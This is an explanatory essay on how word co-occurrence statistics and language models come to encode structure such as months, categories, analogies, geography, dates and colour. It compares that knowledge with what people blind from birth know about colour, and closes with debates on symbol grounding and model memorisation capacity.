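Here the help comes from seasonal words. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, meaning one that influences the text without appearing in the table. In this case it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability is

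P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on either side. Two words that share a favourite season then meet more often than chance, even if neither has any direct connection to the other. Averaged over the year, the excess depends only on the interval between their favourite times, which is the regularity that the derivation of the circle assumed.

The model also explains why the deletion did so little damage. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Zeroing a 12-by-12 block can shift an eigenvalue by at most 12 times the largest entry in the block, however large the vocabulary is, so the change is negligible when there are enough seasonal words. By the same reasoning, an association that only a few words share has a small eigenvalue, and vectors with few dimensions lose it.

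Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation with much smaller tables. With the month-to-month entries still at zero, they could recover the order of the months from a table of the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not from one of the months and the words "one" to "seventeen". As they added seasonal words, the reconstruction error fell as one over the square root of their number, which is also how the error of an average falls as independent noisy mentions are added. They had picked the seasonal words by comparing them with the month vectors, which favored those words, but randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

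The position of "March" is a kind of average over its associations with hundreds of other words, not only over statements about March and other months. A model trained on text can therefore place two months correctly relative to each other without having read anything that mentions both.

### Coarse categories before fine ones

Nested categories lose detail in the same order. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet's tree of categories, which places "owl" under "bird", "bird" under "animal" and "animal" under "organism". On average, the table's entry for two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the tree. For a group of words about organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps).

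A small example has seven words: "organism", "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" below those. Applying the fitted curve to these words gives the following leading eigenvalues.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words together | 3.5 |
| Plants against animals | 2.7 |
| Flower against tree | 1.8 |
| Bird against fish | 1.8 |

With two dimensions, "bird" and "fish" have identical vectors, though both differ from "flower" and "tree". The next two dimensions separate them. Nava and Wyart prove that this happens in any regular tree of this kind if the association is positive and falls with every step. Swapping the two branches below a fork leaves the table unchanged, so each pattern either depends on level alone or contrasts the two branches of one fork. The main contrast at a higher fork always has an eigenvalue at least as large as the main contrast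 at a lower fork.

Nava and Wyart found the same order in word2vec-style vectors and in the weight vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score each possible next token. Park and colleagues had earlier explained such geometry by what a model needs to do, such as changing "bird" to "fish" while keeping the thing an animal. Nava and Wyart conclude that no mechanism specific to hierarchies is necessary, because ordinary word statistics produce the pattern. Their assumption holds for averages, but individual pairs of words scatter around the curve. They also kept only candidate words with a single sense.

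### Analogies

The best-known regularity in word2vec vectors is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain it by supposing that each word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and that each attribute affects the word's company independently of the rest. Independent effects multiply, so the ratio Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ is a product with one factor per attribute. Its logarithm is a sum. If yes and no are equally common for every attribute, then apart from a constant,

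log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) = γ₁αᵢ₁αⱼ₁ + γ₂αᵢ₂αⱼ₂ + …,

where αᵢ₁ is +1 or −1 depending on whether word i has attribute 1, and γ₁ is that attribute's strength. Vectors with the coordinates √γ₁αᵢ₁, √γ₂αᵢ₂ and so on have exactly these dot products. With royal first and female second, and leaving out the strengths, "king" is (1, −1), "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (−1, 1). King minus man plus woman is (1, 1), which is "queen". If there is room for only one dimension and royalty is the stronger attribute, "king" and "queen" become the same point.

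Korchinski and colleagues tested vectors from Wikipedia on a standard set of 19,544 analogies in 13 families, including plurals and nationalities. When they factorised the logarithm of the ratio, accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off. The logarithm always did better than the ratio itself. They also zeroed the table's entries for the word pairs that define a family, such as each masculine word with its feminine counterpart. Accuracy hardly changed, for the same reason that the circle of months survived. In their simulated version, though, the deletion added noisy eigenvectors, and analogies failed once the vectors had enough dimensions to include them.

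Real words fit the scheme imperfectly. Korchinski and colleagues give the example of "bank", whose several senses complicate its statistics, and some attributes make sense only within a category. The model explains the regularity, but it does not show that speakers or language models treat words as lists of attributes.

### Maps read from a language model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more like a model of the world. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places, people and works through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations, and tested it on names it had not seen. The names don't contain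 the coordinates or dates, so the information the probe finds in the activations has to come from the model's weights.

They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the largest model, with 70 billion weights, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States, 0.84 for the years historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. It was only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones. Accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers.

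Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. A model might store only which country each place is in, and a probe trained on the answers could assign each country its average coordinates. The map would then be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they held out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. In the largest model, holding out the place's country raised that share from 7% to 16%, where guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to other countries but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

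Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found such an ordering without a probe in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. Using the output of commercial embedding models, they drew an axis from a few early texts to a few late ones and ranked other texts by their position along it. This recovered a meaningful chronological order, and a similar method worked for geography. But texts from the same period also share vocabulary, so it is unclear whether the axis measures time or the words typical of a period.

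### The same maps without a language model

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested that alternative by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's probing with static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. He kept their data, train-test split and type of probe, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. The static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, depending on the embedding method. Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in its family, reached 0.87 and 0.78.

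Barenholtz calculated how accurate predictions would be if they used only the average for the correct country or century. These averages alone give an R² of 0.96 for latitude, 0.97 for longitude and 1.00, after rounding, for the year of death. Within a century, no representation came close to putting people in the right order; the correlation between predicted and true years was at most 0.12. Llama-2's advantage therefore lay mostly in choosing the right country or century.

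Part of this advantage comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. An average of word vectors cannot distinguish two towns with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out people that have such a vector.

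| Representation | R² for latitude, longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

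The article vectors match the R² of Pythia-2.8B, another language model, on places and come close to that of Llama-2-7B on years of death. The comparison favors the article vectors because they start with the right article and are trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names, while a language model has to infer from the name which person or place is meant. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed associations can be sufficient, not as a fair competitor to language models.

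The claim that the advantage is mostly coarse also depends partly on the use of R². Since 96% to 97% of the variation in coordinates lies between countries, almost any gain in R² has to come from choosing the right country more often. The article vectors have about the same R² as Pythia, but their median error is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's.

In another test, Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. When he also removed what the static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations hold some geographic detail within countries that averaged word vectors do not account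 for, although a probe trained to minimise error over the whole world makes little use of it.

When a whole continent was left out of the probe's training data, every representation, including Llama-2's, did worse on that continent than predicting the average position. This is a harder test than Gurnee and Tegmark's, which held out countries, because a held-out country usually has neighbours in the training data. When whole periods were held out, the two language models did slightly better than predicting the average, with R² of 0.11 and 0.19, while the static vectors had R² below zero.

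These results make a successful probe weaker evidence that a language model has a model of the world, but they do not rule out a map. Karkada and colleagues' derivation implies that word statistics contain a coarse map, because words for nearby places appear in similar contexts. A language model that learned only superficial statistics could therefore still have one. Whether a map learned only from words has any connection to the places themselves is a separate question, about grounding. The largest language model Barenholtz used was Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and larger models may represent more.

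### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same check to two claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported in 2026 that a direction in the activations of 25 language models separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. Their main set has 200 first-person sentences, half about physical, social or other kinds of pain and half about other experiences, such as fear or painless sensations. Barenholtz measured the separation as the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, against 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models and 0.73 for a count of keywords. The word vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, at 0.66 to 0.71, whereas every language model separated the two.

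Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to write stories about characters with particular emotions without using the word for the emotion or its direct synonyms. A direction in the activations that identifies the emotion could then seem to represent the concept rather than the word. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model wrote about 12 emotions under the same rule. Averaged word vectors assigned 41% to 51% of the held-out stories to the right emotion, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. The static vectors for the emotion words alone, without training on any stories, got 28% to 33%.

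Banning a word doesn't remove the words that usually appear with it, so a story about grief without the word "grief" still resembles other stories about grief. This undermines the ban as a control. It has less bearing on the language models' other results, in which adding the pain or emotion direction to the activations changed what the models wrote. Static vectors cannot reproduce those experiments because they don't generate text.

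### Whether models use the geometry

That kind of intervention is also the best reply to the objection that a probe for dates or places may read information the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose activity tracks location or time, and intervened on them to check that they affect the model's predictions. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) goes further by steering Llama-2-7B along the whole curve that represents time.

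Modell's probe finds the functions of the year that a linear formula can predict most accurately from the activations, rather than predicting the year directly. It then finds the direction in which the model stores each function. Together, these functions and directions trace a curve with a point for every year. For 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, some of the functions could be predicted more accurately than the year itself, and combinations of the first five roughly separated the decades. Modell then added vectors from this curve to the activations at one layer while the model completed a sentence about when a work came out. His choice of point on the curve influenced which year the model gave.

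Modell's experiment shows that the model's answers depend on the geometry, which comparing probes could not establish. It doesn't show that the geometry contains anything beyond word associations. A vector for 1975 might work by making a song's activations resemble those of other works from the 1970s, and the associations Barenholtz describes would be enough for that. Both can be right, since Barenholtz explains where the information comes from and Modell tests how the model uses it.

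Karkada and colleagues cite other cases in which language models use such shapes to compute, for example to do arithmetic that wraps around or to decide where to break a line of text. On a circle of months, adding five months is a rotation of 150 degrees, which takes November to April. Word2vec places November on much the same circle, but it has no later layers that could perform the rotation.

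## Colour known only through words

Colour allows a stricter test of what words can convey than dates or places do, because people can experience it directly only through sight. Someone blind from birth must learn about colours from language, as must a model trained only on text. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) explain in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* why colour is also a better test than visual words in general. A blind person can connect visual words such as "glimmer" and "stare" with other sensations, because things that glimmer tend to be smooth and staring takes muscular effort. Redness has no such counterpart in touch or hearing.

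### What people blind from birth know

In *Language and Experience* (1985), Landau and Gleitman studied Kelli, a child blind from birth. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that, at four, she knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that only the eyes can perceive it. This goes against the philosopher John Locke's view that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might think yellow was a texture. Kelli also understood "look" differently from sighted children. When told to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back.

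Sight does seem to help children start using such words. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see".

By adulthood, blind people know a good deal about how colours relate. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 survey of research on abstract concepts, reports that they can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, and that they know colours form a circle, a shape that word counts can also produce. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people did, but less strongly.

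People born blind know much less about which things have which colours. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile. They then correlated these shares between the groups and compared each participant's piles with each group's shares.

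| Correlation | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Sighted individuals with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Blind individuals with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Blind individuals with blind group | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. The blind participants did not group the animals this way. They also agreed little with each other, so they did not share a different set of beliefs about the animals' colours.

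Group averages agree better than individuals do, as one would expect if part of each person's error is independent of everyone else's. When participants ranked animals by size, individual sighted participants agreed with a separate sighted group on an average of 81% of the ranking, and individual blind participants on only 50%. Yet the average rankings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical. For colour, even the average of 20 blind people matched the sighted group poorly.

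This was surprising, because colour was the easiest of the three properties to put into words. When sighted participants described their piles, they used fewer different words for colours than for shapes or textures and agreed more on which to use. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mainly infer appearance from what kind of thing something is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. The blind participants' colour piles followed how closely the animals were related to a small extent (a correlation of 0.21), while the sighted participants' piles did not (0.03). But kind is a poor guide to colour, since polar bears are closely related to grizzlies but are white like swans.

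### Knowing why without knowing which

A second experiment separated knowledge of particular colours from an understanding of why things have colours. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people, and *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) summarises the results. The researchers asked participants for the common colours of 54 kinds of object. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow for bananas, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

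Both groups drew the same distinction between objects on an imaginary island, such as a green gem that its inhabitants used for power. The researchers had invented these objects, so nobody could have answered from memory. The two groups also gave similar explanations. For things whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention and a quarter to visibility. In the Johns Hopkins University press release *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, Rosen gives the example of polar bears, which a person might think are white for camouflage or black to absorb heat. The second answer gets the colour wrong, but both show an understanding that an animal's colour can serve a purpose.

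Someone can therefore know that all bananas have the same colour without knowing which colour it is. Averaging over remembered bananas would not produce this combination, because the average would include the colour. The general knowledge probably draws on what people say about ripeness, camouflage, fashion and road signs, much of which never mentions bananas.

Hauptman and colleagues looked for the same kind of reasoning in people's estimates of how many colours an object has. They asked about 60 manufactured objects, paired by similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job, such as a fairy tale book, but not the other, such as an instruction manual. On average, the estimates of each of 19 people blind from birth had a correlation of 0.59 with the average estimates of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for another 19 sighted people. Each group's average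 estimates also correlated with other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be, at 0.82 for the blind participants and 0.84 for the sighted ones.

OpenAI's GPT-4 gave estimates that correlated at about 0.5 with those of individuals in both groups. For the differences within pairs, its estimates correlated at 0.60 with the blind group's but at only 0.23 with the sighted group's. With 30 pairs, the gap between these two correlations could be due to chance, so it may not mean that the model and the blind participants drew on the same source. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text, but images may have contributed to its training. Although that version accepted only text, OpenAI had introduced GPT-4 as a model that could also take images, and it has not published the training data.

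GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen usually have a base color", which is what a sighted writer would say. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of how it reaches its estimates.

### What people leave unsaid

Another explanation for why blind people know so little about animals' colours is that people may rarely mention them, even if they may find them easy to describe when a researcher asks. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, point out that few people write something as obvious as "a strawberry is red". Ostarek and Bottini likewise report that the typical colours of animals are surprisingly hard to extract from what sighted people say.

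Anceresi and colleagues also cite an analysis by Lewis and colleagues, who compared word vectors with the animal piles from the 2019 experiment. The vectors predicted the shape piles better than the colour piles, and they predicted the colour piles only for the blind group, with a fairly small effect. So blind people's guesses about colour may partly reflect which words occur together, even though this is a poor source of information about colour. They may also infer colour from an animal's kind, since word vectors contain information about kind too.

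Anceresi and colleagues' own evidence that blind people rely more on word statistics came from 42 Italian speakers, half of them blind from an early age, who had to decide quickly whether a sound was a real word. Both groups were faster for words whose vectors had close neighbours, and the effect was about one and a half times as large in the blind group. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

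Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people mention them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green. If writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 20% of the green ones, the text will contain 9 mentions of yellow bananas and 20 of green ones. A model that averages over these mentions would estimate that 69% of bananas are green. Ten times as much text would give the same estimate, because averaging does not remove an error that writers share, and they all tend to leave out the colour of yellow bananas.

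Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *The World of an Octopus*. They asked people what colours 521 common objects are, then compared the answers with the colours that language models predicted and with how often each colour appeared with the object in text. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the text than with the people's answers. Models also trained on images did better. The text-only models had accurately learned what people write about the colours of objects, but they got the colours wrong because the writing was unrepresentative.

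Text also contains indirect evidence that can offset reporting bias, such as comparisons to the colour of a banana or remarks that a green one isn't ripe. A model that combines such evidence could infer a banana's usual colour better than one that only counts how often "green banana" and "yellow banana" appear.

### The geometry of colour terms

This bias should affect what models learn about relations between colours less than what they learn about the typical colours of objects, because the relations depend on everything people write about red and orange, not only on statements of the obvious. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether the representations of colour words in text-only models have the same geometry as human colour vision.

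The human data came from 51 Americans who named 330 colour samples. The study kept the 18 most common names and placed each sample in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. Its three axes run from dark to light, green to red, and blue to yellow. Each name's position was the average position of the samples given that name.

The researchers used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all trained on text alone. They put each colour word into 366 sentences built from three patterns, such as "the skirt is red", using the same objects for every colour. They averaged the activations over these sentences to get one vector per colour.

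They couldn't compare positions in the two spaces directly, because the model vectors have 1,024 dimensions and the colour space has three. Instead, they compared two lists of similarities, one from each space, for the 153 possible pairs of the 18 colours. In the model, the similarity of two colours was the correlation between their vectors. In the colour space, it was

exp(−0.001 × d²),

where d is the distance between them. At a distance of 10 the similarity is 0.90, at 50 it is 0.08, and at 100 it is practically 0. The formula expresses the idea that beyond a certain point, colours just look entirely different.

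Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures the agreement between the lists using only the order of the similarities. If there are no ties, the two spaces agree on which of two randomly chosen pairs of colours is more similar with probability (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0 therefore means 50% agreement and a τ of 0.24 means 62%.

Abdou and colleagues also trained a probe to predict a sample's position in the colour space from a vector. The probe's score is the share of the variation it explains, minus the share it explains when the samples' colours are shuffled. The table gives the results for two of the language models, using the best layer of each, and for two simpler methods.

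| Representation | Rank correlation τ | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence within three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Static word vectors (fastText) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |

All four correlations are statistically significant, so even a table of neighbouring words contains part of the structure of human colour vision. In both BERT and the colour space, for example, violet is near purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black. The agreement comes mainly from such broad clusters, but the order within each cluster often differs.

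Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models capture the structure markedly better than the simple methods do. These figures support that conclusion only weakly. BERT's best layer scores barely higher than the static vectors, and choosing the best layer favours BERT. Its average over all layers, 0.19, is lower than the static vectors' score.

The probe scores are also less impressive than they look. People often disagreed about a sample's name, so Abdou and colleagues represented each sample by a weighted average of the vectors for the names it received. A sample that some people called blue and others turquoise got a vector between the two. Those proportions come from sighted people looking at the samples, and they already contain a lot of information about where each sample lies. The control shuffles the colours, which breaks the link between the samples and their positions,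 but it doesn't test how well the proportions would predict those positions if the names had meaningless vectors. The information in the proportions could explain why such different methods all scored between 0.71 and 0.78. The rank correlation doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence about the words themselves.

Colour words matched the colour space less well if they often occurred in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", which have little to do with how anything looks. The match was better for words that occur in varied grammatical roles and describe a wide range of nouns. This is consistent with the idea that an average is most informative when its errors are varied enough to cancel. A higher share of plain assertions, such as "the banana is yellow", made no significant difference.

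Most of the names in this experiment are single, common words. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) extends the test to 953,522 descriptions that users of a website made up for particular colours, from concrete ones such as "red pine brown" to abstract ones such as "mysterious skyscape". For BERT, RoBERTa and T5, the match with the colour space was low overall and fell further as the descriptions became more subjective. Whether a description contained an ordinary colour word made little difference. BERT's average probe score was 0.40 for descriptions with one and 0.38 for those without.

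Loyola and colleagues suggest that subjective and abstract descriptions may require grounding, meaning a connection to perception or action. But part of the fall is likely to reflect how little such descriptions say about the colour, since sighted people would also struggle to guess which colour someone meant by "mysterious skyscape". Separating the two causes would require comparing the models with sighted people who guess colours from the same descriptions.

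The models did better when Loyola and colleagues asked them to compare colours. After seeing several completed examples, the models filled in the missing word in a sentence such as "rotten meat red is … than ripe red pepper", where the answer is "darker". There were 81 possible answers, and the models often ranked the right one first, even for subjective descriptions. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models have learned relations between colours that they cannot translate into positions in a colour space.

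However, the scores are hard to interpret, because their significance depends on how evenly the right answers were spread over the 81 words. The measure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. On a set of descriptions of yellows, the models scored between 0.68 and 0.88. If "darker" and "lighter" were the only right answers and equally common, a model that always ranked them first and second would score 0.75 without knowing anything about the colours.

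### Senses and movement

Colour is only one part of what people know from experience. Xu and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They used two existing sets of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Some ratings, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, have no direct link to the senses or movement. Others measure how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, or how much they use a body part, such as the hands or feet, when they deal with it.

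The models' answers matched people's most closely on the ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, less closely on the sensory ratings and least on the motor ones. This fits the idea that text conveys evaluations better than bodily experience, since writers often say whether they like something but seldom mention which muscles they used.

Lacking a sense does not by itself lead to different ratings, though. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind from an early age and 17 sighted ones to rate 100 nouns in much the same way, on a scale from 0 to 5. The blind participants rated how strongly people experience the things by sight at 4.09 on average and the sighted ones at 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant in this small sample. The blind participants gave higher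 ratings for touch, averaging 3.35 against 2.74.

The question was about what people in general experience, so a blind participant could answer it from what they had heard. A language model can also draw on people's descriptions, though only in text, but the models in Xu and colleagues' study diverged from people on sensory ratings. Blind people may do better because they can relate what they hear about sight to their other senses. For example, they can feel an apple's shape and size and know that sighted people see them.

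Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on images as well as text agreed more closely with people on ratings related to vision. The commercial models they compared also differ in size and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images. But agreement improved most where images would be expected to help, which makes a difference in general ability a less likely explanation.

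Images seem to matter less for learning how colour words relate to one another. In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major differences between text-only models and two models that had also learned from pictures or video. Text may already supply most of these relations but leave out the typical colours of objects, which images show even when no one mentions them.

Most leading models now train on images as well as text, so their knowledge of colour is weak evidence of what a model can learn from words alone. The clearest evidence still comes from older and smaller models such as BERT, which are much weaker than current models. A text-only model as large as current ones might do better, but researchers can't test this with the public models.

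### Words defined by other words

Even if a model's colour words matched the colour space perfectly, they might not mean anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them stood for. Harnad argued that some symbols must connect to the world through perception.

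Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one of the people. It can keep up small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, and argue that a system given only the expressions cannot learn that relation.

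The bear example is now a weak part of the argument, because current language models can readily give such advice. Unlike the octopus, which overheard only two people, they have processed a vast amount of writing, including accounts of bears and instructions for making things from sticks. But even if the octopus gave good advice, that would not prove it understood what it was saying. The deeper objection is that relations between symbols may fit the world in more than one way.

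Suppose a system knows only how similar each pair of colours on a perfectly regular colour wheel is. If every name moved halfway round the wheel, so that "red" named green and "green" named red, all the similarities would stay the same, so the system could not tell which arrangement was correct.

Real colours are less regular. For instance, yellow is lighter than blue, and some parts of the colour space have more names than others. These irregularities rule out many of the alternatives. Text also connects red with blood and green with grass, which narrows the possibilities further, but a defender of Harnad can reply that "blood" and "grass" are just more words in the dictionary.

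One answer is that words are connected to the world through the people who write them. Text associates red with blood because people saw blood and wrote about it. If blood were green, the text would be different, and so would a model trained on it. Mollo and Millière (2023) develop a version of this answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish five things that philosophers and scientists call grounding, including sensorimotor grounding, which links a representation to perception and action, and referential grounding, which makes it about something in the world. They argue that the objection concerns only referential grounding, and that this depends on the right kind of causal history.

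A causal chain alone would not be enough for reference. Tree rings depend on past rainfall, but most people would not say that they refer to it. On Mollo and Millière's account, a representation must also have acquired the function of carrying information about the world. They think some language models meet this condition, especially those adjusted using people's judgements of their answers. When people reward true answers, training favours the internal states that carry the right information.

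Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning requires such a link. They argue that much of a concept's meaning consists in its role among other concepts. In their view, the concept of a banana is partly defined by its connections with fruit, ripeness and peeling. Since these roles lie in the relations between a system's internal states, finding out whether the system has the concept requires examining those states, and knowing that it learned by predicting words from text is not enough. The match between colour words and the colour space is evidence of the kind they ask for, although it covers only one small set of relations.

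The two sides disagree less than the octopus thought experiment suggests. Harnad accepts that language can pass grounding on, so that somebody who knows horses and stripes from experience can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning if its text came with some further connection to the world, and that models trained only on text can be useful. Piantadosi and Hill claim that language models capture important aspects of meaning, not all of it. Mollo and Millière treat the objection as a problem that a model has to overcome, and claim only that certain models do so.

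The studies of blind people are compatible with both Harnad's view and that of Piantadosi and Hill. They show that somebody can learn a great deal about colour without seeing it, which counts against Locke. But a blind person learns colour words after touching, tasting and hearing many other things, so Harnad can argue that they learn about colour the way somebody who has never seen a zebra learns what one is, through words already connected to experience. A text-only model has no such experience to build on. Piantadosi and Hill can answer that the blind participants' understanding of why stop signs share a colour consists of the kind of relations that text can convey.

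Adding images to the training data would not end the dispute either. Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model turns both a picture of a banana and the word "banana" into lists of numbers, and it can learn to associate the two lists. That still leaves open what makes either list about bananas.

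## How much a network can store, and when it starts to generalise

A model can lack a detail because nobody wrote it down, as often happens with the colour of bananas, or because its weights had no room for it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight), though this figure depends heavily on the training method. In their experiments, models memorised until they ran out of room and only then began to generalise by learning reusable patterns. However, experiments on arithmetic show that networks can find a general rule with most of their memory unused.

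### Separating detail from general knowledge

A model can complete a sentence from its training data without having stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains a request for the value of 2¹⁰⁰, followed by all 31 digits. A model that can multiply might produce those digits without having been trained on them. Morris and colleagues therefore count as unintended memorisation only the information a model holds about its training data beyond what general knowledge of such data would supply.

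Write X for the training data, M for the trained model and T for the true process that generates such data. The total stored information is the mutual information between X and M, which is H(X) − H(X | M), where H is uncertainty in bits and the bar means "given". Of this total,

unintended memorisation = H(X | T) − H(X | T, M),

and the rest is generalisation.

Nobody knows the true process that generates real text, so Morris and colleagues substitute a reference model and measure uncertainty by the length of a compressed file. If a model gives a text the probability p, a compression program can use the model to write that text in about −log₂ p bits. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If it takes 220 bits with the trained model, the program uses the reference model instead, and the memorisation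 is zero.

### Random strings

Random strings remove the need for an approximate reference model. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens by choosing each token uniformly and independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. The strings share no pattern that would help predict a new one, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored something about those particular strings.

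The researchers trained networks with GPT-2's design on sets of strings, varying the size of the set and training each network for a million steps. The networks memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total amount stored stopped rising, so the networks stored less of each string on average. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, which is equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, the number of bits per parameter ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 and averaged 3.51.

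Those networks used 16 bits of computer memory for each weight. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average memorised per weight to only 3.83 bits, so the extra digits added little storage. The estimate of about 3.6 bits also predicted the total memorised from strings of other lengths and vocabularies, with an average error below 2%. It is a lower bound on what such networks could store, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

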